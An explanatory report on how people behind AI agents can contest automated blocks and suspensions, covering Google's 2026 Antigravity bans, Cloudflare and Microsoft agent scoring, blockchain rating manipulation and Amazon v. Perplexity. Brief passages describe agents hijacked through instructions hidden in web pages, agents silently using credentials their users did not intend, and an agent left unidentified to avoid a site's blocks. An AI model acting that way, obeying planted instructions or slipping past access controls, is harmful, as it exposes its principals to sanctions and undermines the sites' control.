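# How the people and firms behind AI agents can challenge automatic sanctions

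## What an automatic sanction on an AI agent is and whom it hurts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, to carry out a task for someone. Agents do much of this work on services that other companies run, where they log in to accounts, send requests to models, visit shops and pay with cards. Those companies use software to detect agents that look abusive, compromised or unreliable, and often let the same software act against them. An automatic sanction is a block, restriction, downgrade or suspension that software imposes without a person deciding the individual case. It hurts the person or organisation the agent works for, who may have broken no rule or may not have known the rule existed.

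People disputed automated decisions long before AI agents existed, mostly over refused loans, deleted posts and closed accounts. Much of the law and practice that applies to agents comes from those disputes. A wave of suspensions at Google in February 2026 shows where it fits agents imperfectly.

### Google's suspensions of February 2026

Google sells Antigravity, a programming environment in which AI agents write and run code, and publishes Gemini CLI, a tool that does similar work from a command line. Both use Google's Gemini models. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, about $250 for the top plan, and log in with a Google account. The login produces an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program use the account without the password. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs commands and opens files on its user's computer, and it works with models from various companies. Some subscribers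 connected it to Gemini with their Antigravity token. OpenClaw's requests then went through the flat-price subscription instead of the API keys that Google offers for other companies' software and bills by use.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that complaints about a "403" error, the code for a refused request, began to flood Google's support forums and Reddit around 12 to 14 February. In the error message, Google told users that it had disabled the service in their account for a violation of its terms, and gave an email address for anyone who thought this was a mistake. Users had received no warning. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Khoshbahar described going three days without access to a $249-a-month plan or an answer from support. Khoshbahar argued that if OpenClaw was the problem, Google could have blocked the connection without restricting the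 paying account.

Users in *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent* report that when they asked for help, Google Cloud support sent them to Google One, the desk for consumer subscriptions, which sent them back. One developer wrote in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* that support said a record on Google's servers was corrupt or missing, then advised clearing the browser cache, then asked for proof of age. Another user in Khoshbahar's thread waited three weeks before Google refused by letter to lift the suspension, citing a "zero tolerance policy".

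Google blamed overload. In a post on X that VentureBeat printed, Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google DeepMind, wrote that "a massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users. He said Google had needed a quick way to cut off people who were not using the product as intended. He accepted that some of them had not known the rule, and promised those users a way back. In a follow-up, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that on many of the blocked accounts, over 90% of traffic came from outside Antigravity. A high share does not prove heavy use, however. Forum users reported suspensions after a single day with another coding agent, or after only two requests from one, and an account whose only two requests came from outside would have a share of 100%. If those reports are accurate, "malicious" was the wrong word for many of the people Google cut off, however real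 the overload was.

Users also replied that the rule was unclear, and they had a point. One undated copy of Google's Antigravity terms has no clause on outside tools. During the suspensions, a forum user in *Important Reminder* quoted a Section 6 that prohibited use "in connection with products not provided by us". Another undated copy names OpenClaw as an example of a breach. Google probably added the general ban first and the OpenClaw example later, but without dates this is an inference. The Gemini CLI rule may have been even newer. A commenter in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*, a Hacker News discussion, traced the relevant clause to an edit made two days earlier. One subscriber had asked Google's support desk first, and it confirmed that he could use OpenClaw with his plan, according to a chat transcript posted to the forum.

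The users' case is still incomplete, because anyone who read the general wording of Section 6 could have worked out that OpenClaw was a product not provided by Google. The complaint is strongest for people who signed up under the earlier terms and for those who asked and got the wrong answer.

On 27 February the Antigravity team restored access for everyone it had restricted over third-party tools, according to the announcement reproduced in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026). Google's forum staff described the method as a "system-wide automated unban", so software lifted the automatic restrictions in bulk and nobody had to decide whether any particular user had been in the right. Several people discovered the change only by trying the tool again. Google kept the rule, and its FAQ now listed Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as examples of forbidden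 software and recommended a paid API key for anyone who wanted to use such a tool with Gemini.

Google switched to an appeal form for later suspensions. The maintainers of Gemini CLI had posted a notice about the bans on the code-hosting site GitHub, as discussion 20632, and users understood from it that a link to a form would follow. In a forum post titled *Appeal*, a developer reported filling in the form, acknowledging the policy on outside tools and regaining access in three days. Another user, in a separate post also titled *Appeal*, had received neither the form nor any email. A third, in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, found a checkbox but no field for an explanation.

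On 28 November a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and other developers took it for another Antigravity ban. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its anti-hijacking systems. Noah had activated a gifted trial on an account he had not used for some time. Copes (2026), in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, reproduced a company statement that the standard response to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service. Google had not treated users this way in February. On 1 December it rewrote the terms to match the statement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, a user who violates the terms now loses only Antigravity access and can appeal to get it back. Developers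 may also run Antigravity itself from inside other tools, but using its login token in a different product, as the OpenClaw users had done, is still against the rules.

### From the agent to the account to the person

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer is the party that configures the agent and puts it into operation. A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home is both, but *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* describes a case where they were different parties. A user was running Antigravity for a non-profit's environmental conservation work. The user, as deployer, had learned of the rule and corrected the offending setting the evening before the block arrived, but the block still stopped the non-profit's work.

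A provider is the company that supplies the model or agent product the deployer uses. An enforcer is the provider, marketplace, payment network or public authority that imposes the sanction. Google was both provider and enforcer. There is little evidence that it had a competitive motive, though VentureBeat raised the suspicion, pointing out that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined Google's rival OpenAI a week before the crackdown became news. The first errors predate the announcement of his move, and Google still let OpenClaw use the paid API. But Google alone decided appeals, even though it had also written the rule, supplied the service and borne the cost of the extra traffic.

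Google could not switch off a program on somebody else's computer, so it sanctioned the account the program used to log in. In the "zero tolerance" letter, Google explained that the suspension covered Antigravity, Gemini CLI and anything else that relied on the same internal interface. A developer who had tried OpenClaw for an afternoon therefore lost access to Google's own tools as well. Users who had prepaid for a year saw no prospect of a refund, and others said that Google kept billing them for a service they could not access.

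Google and some users disagree about whether the suspensions also covered Gmail and YouTube. Google insisted that it had cut off only Antigravity. Some users said they had lost everything, and one posted Google's email as proof, but PiunikaWeb noted that Google gave no exact reason in it and did not mention OpenClaw. Noah's case suggests how both sides could have been honest. Google runs separate systems against account hijacking, and a user who loses an account to one of them in the same week as a ban wave will naturally blame the ban wave. The dispute would have been settled by a proper statement of reasons, in which the enforcer tells the affected party what it decided, under which rule, on which facts and how to challenge it.

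### The range of sanctions

The measures in common use range in severity from a refused request to suspension. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) summarises reporting by 404 Media that in autumn 2026 people using Anthropic's Claude Code to take apart the software in their own gadgets ran into "safety checks" when they asked it to decompile a program. Some users of OpenAI's Codex got warnings for similar work or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", among them someone studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer later called the blocks "mostly accidental".

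A rate limit slows the agent but lets it continue. Anthropic throttled Claude Code in 2025 after finding, it said, that some subscribers were running it around the clock. A fallback sends the request to a weaker model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it sent requests that its software flagged as risky for cybersecurity to the older GPT-5.2. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

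Other enforcers use different sanctions. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, keeps a list of verified bots that its customers can choose to admit. In August 2025 it removed the AI search company Perplexity from the list for allegedly disguising its crawlers, an accusation Perplexity disputed. People at Cloudflare made that decision, but its filters then applied it automatically across the sites that relied on the list. In early 2026 ClawHub, the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, adopted a rule that hides an add-on once more than three users have reported it. The payment company Stripe scores card payments for fraud risk and by default blocks those in the highest band, whether a person or an agent makes them.

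| Sanction, mildest first | What stops | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | One step of one task | Rewording the request, or another model |
| Rate limit | Speed | Waiting |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Quality, perhaps unnoticed | Restored access, for instance after an identity check |
| Declined payment | One purchase | Another card or a call to the bank, if the goods are still on sale |
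| Loss of verified status | Access to many sites at once | A new decision by whoever keeps the list |
| Removal from a marketplace | New customers, and often updates for old ones | A moderator's review |
| Account suspension | Everything that depends on the login | A successful appeal, or a change of policy |

The order is rough, because severity and ease of reversal do not always go together. A declined payment takes a second and affects nothing else, but if the agent was buying the last seat on a flight, reversing the decision later will not recover the seat. A suspension can be devastating and still take the enforcer one command to lift, as Google demonstrated, but lifting it does not restore the fortnight lost in between.

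The dispute in February was partly about which measure Google should use. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a subscriber listed the limits Google already had, including five-hour windows and weekly caps, and asked the company to throttle heavy agents instead of suspending accounts. The request is reasonable, but the existing caps may not protect the service. A flat price covers its costs only if most subscribers stay well below their caps, so a tool that lets everyone reach the cap can overload the service without anyone exceeding a limit. That would justify tighter caps or blocking OpenClaw's connection, but it is harder to see how it justified suspending people whom Google had never contacted about the problem.

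An interim sanction takes effect at once and lasts until someone has reviewed the case. Enforcers need such sanctions because they cannot wait for a hearing while an agent empties a bank account. The February suspensions also took effect at once, but Google had set no date for a review and seems to have planned none for some users.

### Contestability, recourse and algorithmic recourse

Contestability means that affected parties can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Recourse is broader and includes every route to a correction, such as explanation, appeal, outside review, court action and repair of the loss. February's users eventually got some recourse when their access came back, but very little contestability. The bulk reversal came from reconsidering the policy rather than individual cases, and the checkbox form, judging from users' descriptions, let people accept the rule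 but not deny having broken it.

The amnesty makes it hard to learn how often Google's software was wrong, because nobody reviewed the suspensions. Without reviews, there is no way to calculate an overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer reverses. A false positive is a sanction on an agent or account that did not do what the rule forbids. Noah's suspension was one, and Google itself used the term. Most of the February suspensions probably were not, since the users had connected OpenClaw. Those users objected to the rule, the silence and the size of the penalty. There was also no outside body that could have made a default decision, which is a ruling for the complainant because the enforcer did not supply the evidence needed for review.

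Machine-learning researchers use "algorithmic recourse" for something narrower, and the shared word causes confusion. They ask what a person could change in order to get a different output from the same model. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu gave the idea its standard form in 2019, in work on credit scoring. Let $x$ be the facts about an applicant, $f$ the classifier, and $A(x)$ the set of changes the applicant is actually able to make. Recourse is then the cheapest change that turns a refusal into an approval:

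$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

Someone the bank has refused might learn that paying off one credit card would be enough to change the decision. But the method takes the classifier as given, so it doesn't help a person who complains that the classifier is wrong or that the bank has mixed up two customers.

Each can exist without the other. The developer who regained access in three days had a successful appeal but no algorithmic recourse in the researchers' sense, a plain statement of which behaviour had to change. The developer assumed OpenClaw was the cause and stopped connecting it to Google. According to the developer's later account in *Appeal*, the actual trigger was an extension for tracking usage quotas, which had been sending messages automatically in the background to start quota resets early. The extension kept sending them, and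 Google suspended the account again as a repeat offender.

### Why an agent's case is not like a deleted post

A person appealing a sanction on an AI agent may only just have learned what the agent did, whereas someone appealing the removal of a post wrote it and can argue about what it meant. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a user reported running OpenClaw with Kimi, a Chinese model, when the agent fell back to an Antigravity login left over from an old test. Google banned the account. Another subscriber described the same silent fallback in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* and said they had been trying to keep the agent separate from Antigravity. A third, in *Antigravity/Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS)*, blamed a plugin called "Antigravity Auth" for copying login tokens without the user's knowledge. All three had a motive to plead ignorance, and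 Google had no easy way to tell who was telling the truth. But an unplanned fallback is plausible, because OpenClaw is built to keep running on its own.

The last of these stories resembles that of a hijacked agent, which misbehaves because an outsider has taken it over, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. A hijacked agent's principal is a victim of the same conduct that the enforcer sanctions.

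Google deals with all such cases by contract. Its Antigravity terms make the user "solely responsible" for what an agent does, and its *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for configuring and supervising agents. There is a good reason for this: the deployer chose the agent, set its permissions and is the only party able to watch it from the inside, and if nobody answered for agents, nobody would supervise them. But a user can be responsible for a loss without being at fault, and a penalty can only correct behaviour the user knows about. It makes sense to hold a user liable for the computing power a stray agent consumed. Treating that user as a knowing abuser requires evidence that they knew what the agent was doing, which the traffic alone does not provide.

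Suspending an agent also interrupts work in progress, whereas removing a post takes down something its author had already finished. The suspension sometimes leaves files half changed or an order half placed, and it delays everything that depends on the result. (Suspending a shopkeeper's social media account can do similar damage, so the difference is one of degree.) A slow appeal therefore harms the agent's principal more with each day it takes. By the time Google restored the accounts, some subscribers had gone two weeks without the tool they were paying for, and others had cancelled and moved their work to a competitor.

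## How the automated judgment is made and where it goes wrong

Software that sanctions AI agents usually collects signals about an agent, combines them into a score, compares the score with a threshold, and takes the action the enforcer has chosen for that result. Different companies often control different steps. A website may get its scores from Cloudflare but set its own threshold, so a principal whose agent the website has blocked may not know which company to complain to.

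### What the software looks at

Many of the signals come from traffic. Each request an agent sends to a website carries an IP address, a "user agent" string that names the browser or program, and details of how that program sets up encryption, which together form a fingerprint. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined how much a web server can learn from the fingerprint of a single request, using 12 tools that ranged from the download program cURL to agents built on language models. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) added the timing of traffic and behaviour inside the browser, and tried to identify the agent system behind each visit.

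A fingerprint identifies software better than it identifies the person using it, and sometimes it fails to identify even the software. Many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that this makes their user agent strings generic. Operators can also fake the string. An emerging method called Web Bot Auth lets an agent declare its identity by cryptographically signing its requests, but it is voluntary, and some agents do not identify themselves at all.

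Enforcers also look at credentials, the account or token an agent logs in with. Content classifiers check prompts, code or images for forbidden material. User complaints can also trigger sanctions; on ClawHub, for example, a few reports are enough to hide an add-on. Some software reads ratings other parties have given an agent. All of this is indirect evidence. A valid token shows which account an agent used, but the account's owner may not have known the agent was using it, and a complaint may come from a competitor.

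### Microsoft's risk levels for agents

Microsoft Entra, a service that organisations use to control who can sign in to their systems, now gives AI agents their own identities. Microsoft says it learns a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. The system can flag an agent for opening resources it does not usually open, signing in more often than usual, trying to reach something it has no permission for, or signing in on behalf of a user already considered risky. Microsoft's own intelligence about attacks, or an administrator's finding that someone has compromised the agent, can also lead to a flag. All of these detections run "offline", meaning after the event rather than during the sign-in.

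The result is a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* describes a standard policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. Customers can add a stricter policy that also blocks medium-risk agents. Microsoft advises them to start in "report-only" mode, which logs what the policy would have blocked but lets it through.

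The claim in the same guidance that "legitimate agents are unaffected" is too optimistic, because the software detects unusual behaviour and legitimate agents sometimes behave unusually. An agent that starts a new project will open unfamiliar files, and one that helps with the accounts will probably sign in more often at the end of the quarter. If the policy never caught legitimate agents, there would be little reason to test it in report-only mode first.

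Microsoft documents two ways to clear a flag. After investigating, an administrator can choose "confirm safe", which sets the risk level to none and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "dismiss risk", which closes the case but still allows the system to flag the same behaviour again. The records behind a flag stay available for up to 90 days. This process works well for a company that runs both the agent and the Entra account. But only people with certain administrator roles can use the report, so an outside supplier whose agent works in a customer's systems has to persuade the customer's administrator to act.

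### Cloudflare's bot score

According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the company gives requests a score from 1 (almost certainly sent by a program) to 99 (almost certainly sent by a human). One component compares requests with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives a confident match a score of 1. Most other scores come from a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that the visitor is human. Cloudflare labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores of 30 or more "likely human". The website's owner then decides whether to block, test or admit requests with a given score.

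Cloudflare's score measures automation, so honest agents get low scores too. In a 2025 post, Cloudflare wrote that one of its own products, Browser Rendering, always gets a score of 1 even though it signs its requests. A website that blocks every request scoring below 30, without exceptions, will therefore turn away well-behaved agents even when Cloudflare has scored them correctly.

Cloudflare's documentation defines a false positive in two ways. *Bot Feedback Loop*, which describes how customers can report bad scores, defines it as a request from a person that Cloudflare scored as automated. Under this definition, blocking an honest shopping agent is not an error. *Submit a feedback report* uses a broader definition, "good traffic flagged as bot", which could cover the shopping agent. Any error rate for such a system is hard to interpret unless the company states which definition it used.

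Scores can also shift when Cloudflare retrains its model, so an agent might lose access to a site without changing its behaviour. Cloudflare accepts in *Handle False Positives from Bot Fight Mode or Super Bot Fight Mode*, updated in August 2026, that its more aggressive settings can block legitimate traffic, human or automated. But the remedies it lists are all for the website's owner, who can write an exception or switch the feature off. Only customers of Cloudflare's enterprise bot service can send feedback reports. The person or firm behind a blocked agent therefore has to find someone at the website willing to help.

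An agent's operator can apply directly to have the agent added to Cloudflare's list of verified bots. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the agent must identify itself reliably, for instance through Web Bot Auth or a published list of addresses, and must not abuse its access. *Verified bots* lists several grounds for removal, including traffic that does not match the stated purpose and unpatched security holes, but describes no way to appeal a removal.

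### Reputation on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents and recording their reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Clients leave numerical ratings that anyone's software can read. A buyer can program its agent to refuse any supplier that scores below, say, 90, although the registry imposes no sanctions. The supplier then loses business because of ratings that the buyer neither wrote nor checked.

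Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 in all. They found that someone could fabricate or destroy a reputation for a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open more wallets and rate from those, a use of many false identities known as a Sybil attack. The study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid feedback left.

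A single rating can also decide the outcome. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to authorise payments, notes that one top rating lifts the median rated agent past a threshold of 90 on each of the three chains. An honest agent can lose out if a competitor buys praise for itself or pays a few cents to give the honest agent a low rating.

An agent cannot remove a false rating from the registry that Xiong and colleagues describe. Only the reviewer can revoke a rating, although anyone can attach a reply. An early draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, would have made false ratings harder to leave by requiring an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. According to the draft, this would only partly prevent spam, and other companies were expected to build services that filter out bad reviewers. A wronged agent would then have to convince each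 of those services separately.

### Why most of the sanctioned agents can be innocent

Suppose that 1,000,000 agents use a service and that 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are abusive. The detector catches 90% of the abusive agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 4,500 abusive agents and 4,975 of the 995,000 innocent ones. If the service suspends every agent the detector flags, only 47% of its 9,475 suspensions are right.

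In general, let $\pi$ be the share of agents that are abusive, $t$ the share of abusive agents that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of innocent agents that it flags. The share of sanctions that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The detector in the example is fairly accurate, but innocent agents outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, so even a low error rate produces thousands of mistakes. If 5% of agents were abusive instead of 0.5%, 90% of the agents the same detector flagged would be abusive. If only 0.05% were abusive, that share would fall to 8%. To tell how many of its suspensions are wrong, an enforcer therefore needs to know how common abuse is among the agents it checks, as well as how its detector did in testing.

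Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrongful sanctions but lets more abuse go undetected. The table shows this trade-off under the simple assumption that the scores of innocent and abusive agents follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is set so that the middle row reproduces the example.

| Innocent agents flagged | Wrongful sanctions | Abusive agents caught | Abusive agents missed | Sanctions that are right |
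|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,750 | 4,930 | 70 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 4,690 | 310 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 4,975 | 4,500 | 500 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 3,890 | 1,110 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2,780 | 2,220 | 97% |

Going from 0.5% to 0.1% spares 3,980 innocent agents and lets about 610 more abusive ones through, so the service spares between six and seven innocent agents for each extra abuser it misses. The next step, to 0.01%, spares fewer than one for each. (Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, and the last row is the least reliable because it depends on a handful of extreme cases.)

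The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing one abuser is as bad as ten wrongful sanctions, 0.5% is the best of the five rows, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.1% is better. So an enforcer should not use one threshold for every sanction. A score that justifies slowing an agent down for an hour may be far too weak to justify closing its principal's account, because a wrongful closure does much more damage.

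The example also assumes that the detector judges each agent once, but real systems check agents repeatedly. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 0.5% of innocent agents every day, about 14% of innocent agents would be flagged at least once within 30 days. In practice, the mistakes probably recur on agents that look odd for some lasting reason. Fewer principals are then affected, but those who are may win an appeal and find their agent blocked again the following week.

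A human check before the sanction takes effect would greatly reduce wrongful suspensions. If staff looked at all 9,475 flags first and recognised nine in ten of the innocent agents, wrongful suspensions would fall to about 500. Discord, the chat service, designed its image-checking system along similar lines, but it still failed.

### Six kinds of error

An appeal has to address the specific mistake behind the sanction. Proof that an agent never sent a request doesn't help if the enforcer's real complaint is that the request broke a rule.

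| Kind of error | What an appeal has to show |
|---|---|
| The act never happened | The detector misread harmless activity |
| Another party's agent did it | The act happened, but the enforcer has the wrong agent or account |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | The outsider was in control at the time and no longer is |
| The act was permitted, or the rule was unclear | The enforcer has the facts right and the rule wrong, or the user could not have known the rule |
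| The enforcer's software was faulty | The system imposed a sanction that the enforcer's own procedure did not call for |
| The score was poisoned or inherited | The score rests on false reports, or on the conduct of someone who shares an account or address |

Google's suspension of Noah Dunnagan's account on 28 November belongs in the first row. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice he received suggested that a bot might have created the account and linked it to several others used to break Google's policies. Dunnagan blamed Antigravity. According to Sharma, he said that Antigravity had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that he was banned while trying to complete it.

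Google admitted the mistake, blamed its anti-hijacking systems and denied any connection with AI use. The detail about the trial on an idle account came from Dunnagan. Faisal writes that Google confirmed this too, but the summary of Google's statement in TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) refers only generally to anomalous signals.

The notice could easily have led Dunnagan to prepare the wrong appeal. Someone accused of running a batch of bot accounts would try to prove that he was human and unconnected to the other accounts, but if Google thinks a stranger has taken over an account, the owner needs to prove that he still controls it. A code sent to his phone might do that in a minute, and Google has since expanded that kind of check. Dunnagan regained access within a day, after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind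 employee had promised to help.

Google described such false positives as rare. Even if they are, that doesn't tell us what share of the accounts Google suspends belong to innocent people. The detector in the worked example wrongly flags only one innocent agent in 200, yet most of its sanctions are wrong.

In 2026, Discord wrongly banned accounts because its system misread images and its software had a bug. The accounts belonged to people, not agents, but the process had the same four steps. Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and when an image looks similar, the system should pause the account's uploads until a staff member reviews the image. Instead, a bug banned the account, as Discord admitted in posts quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. The bug also stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically. Discord counted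 about 8,200 wrongly banned accounts from May until early July, and another 200 in a single weekend.

The similarity match was an ordinary mistake that the review was meant to catch. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* records that accounts stayed banned even after Discord had cleared them. An appeal proving that the picture showed a chessboard would have told the reviewers something they already knew. Those users needed someone to notice that clearing an account did not lift the ban. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Discord paid attention only after the weekend's 200 bans.

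Discord confirmed that a bug had caused it to wrongly ban users over harmless images. Users blamed grids, because chessboards and Minecraft inventories had set off the detector. But in an apology quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only about 200 of the bans to grid-like images and about 8,000 to other harmless ones. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot, though his account is the only source for that accusation. Discord also said it had restored everyone, but other users on X added a note disputing this.

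How far to trust a Discord ban depends on how the 8,000 wrongly banned accounts compare with the number of correct bans over the same months. Windows Central calls 8,000 a very small number beside Discord's 200 million monthly users, which is a fair measure of how likely an ordinary user was to be wrongly banned.

The dispute over OpenAI's "cyber abuse" bans in autumn 2026 is about what the rule permits. A person who takes apart the software in a television may be looking for a way to attack other people's sets or trying to understand their own, and the request to the agent can look the same in both cases. A classifier can therefore identify the activity correctly and still produce the wrong verdict. The OpenAI engineer said that the blocks were mostly accidental, but this general remark does not confirm that the company was wrong about the user with the Samsung televisions. The Google subscriber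 who had asked support about OpenClaw in February and received permission had a stronger case because he could point to the answer.

Enforcers can also blame the wrong party. Cloudflare's customers can block traffic by its JA3 fingerprint, a short code that a server derives from the way a program sets up encryption. Cloudflare warns them that the code matches only the encryption library, which unrelated programs may share, and tells them to check for legitimate users before blocking a fingerprint. Two principals who run the same popular agent will often look alike to a website, so if one misbehaves, the other may lose access too. A website may also trust a company that runs an agent service but not every customer who uses it, a problem Cloudflare calls "transitive trust". Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the customer behind each request, which would let websites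 act against that customer alone.

An appeal based on hijacking is harder to win, partly because the principal may be unable to see what happened. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website can recognise an AI agent from its fingerprint and show it content hidden from human visitors, so the principal could open the same page later and find nothing wrong. Even good proof may not be enough, because some enforcers treat a hijacking as a reason to impose the sanction. Cloudflare removes a service from its verified list if an attacker breaches the service's addresses, and Microsoft sets a compromised agent's risk to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. These sanctions are sensible while the attacker is in control but protect nobody afterwards, so the appeal has to show that the principal has regained control and blocked the attacker's way in.

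A score can also be based on a different user or account. In Microsoft's system, an agent becomes riskier when it signs in for a risky user, whatever the agent itself has done. Google sometimes refuses access to a service because of a violation on a different account. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* tells the user to sign in to that other account, open the email about the violation and appeal from there. This makes sense for someone who owns both accounts, but a person whom Google has linked to a stranger's account by mistake can't follow the instruction, because they can't sign in to that account and never received the email.

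Sanctions can spread between services in the same way. During the uproar over Dunnagan's ban, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google had frozen his Payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone. He said the freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, which led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. He did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, although Sharma notes that this distinction disappeared as the story spread. A Google DeepMind employee said he had contacted Andersen, but Google admitted a mistake only in Dunnagan's case, so Andersen's complaint remains an allegation. If it is accurate, he may have had three sanctions to undo, and only the Payments freeze related directly to his attempted purchase.

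## Who may bring a challenge

Ed Andersen could try to appeal because the accounts he complained about were his own. But when software blocks an AI agent, the person harmed may have no account with the enforcer. For example, a traveller might use a booking agent that a start-up built on another company's model, and the airline that blocks the agent may have no record of the traveller.

Lawyers call the right to bring a challenge "standing". In a US federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. Private companies don't have to apply that test to their appeals, but it is a sensible starting point. With agents, the test will often favour the principal, who suffers the loss but can't explain what happened because the deployer or developer has the logs. A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity has produced the leading court ruling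 on which of these parties is using a website when an agent visits it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, the AI search company that Cloudflare dropped from its list of verified bots, released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a user can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.com. The Assistant then takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

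Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a user agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon once managed to block the Assistant. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before it sued. It filed suit in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

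Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney thought it a close call but found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites a precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly let that party in.

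The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold before the delay ended, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also found that Perplexity had not used the tool to access Amazon's computers, because they took "access" to mean entering a system, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to that. They found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They wrote that Power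 Ventures did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They were unimpressed by Amazon's claim that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option, because customers had chosen to use it. They concluded that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

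No Comet user was a party to the case. The court heard about users' interests because Perplexity had a product to defend and could pay lawyers. Outside groups also helped, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The judges quoted the technical description in EFF's brief as the clearest they had.

The judges also limited their ruling to the likely outcome of two statutory claims on the evidence so far, and the case continues. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether closer control over the Assistant would count as access by Perplexity. Cooley points out that a company is at greater risk if its own servers contact the website. The outcome might therefore differ for a shopper whose agent runs in its provider's data centre, even if the request and the lost purchase were the same. In a footnote, the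 judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

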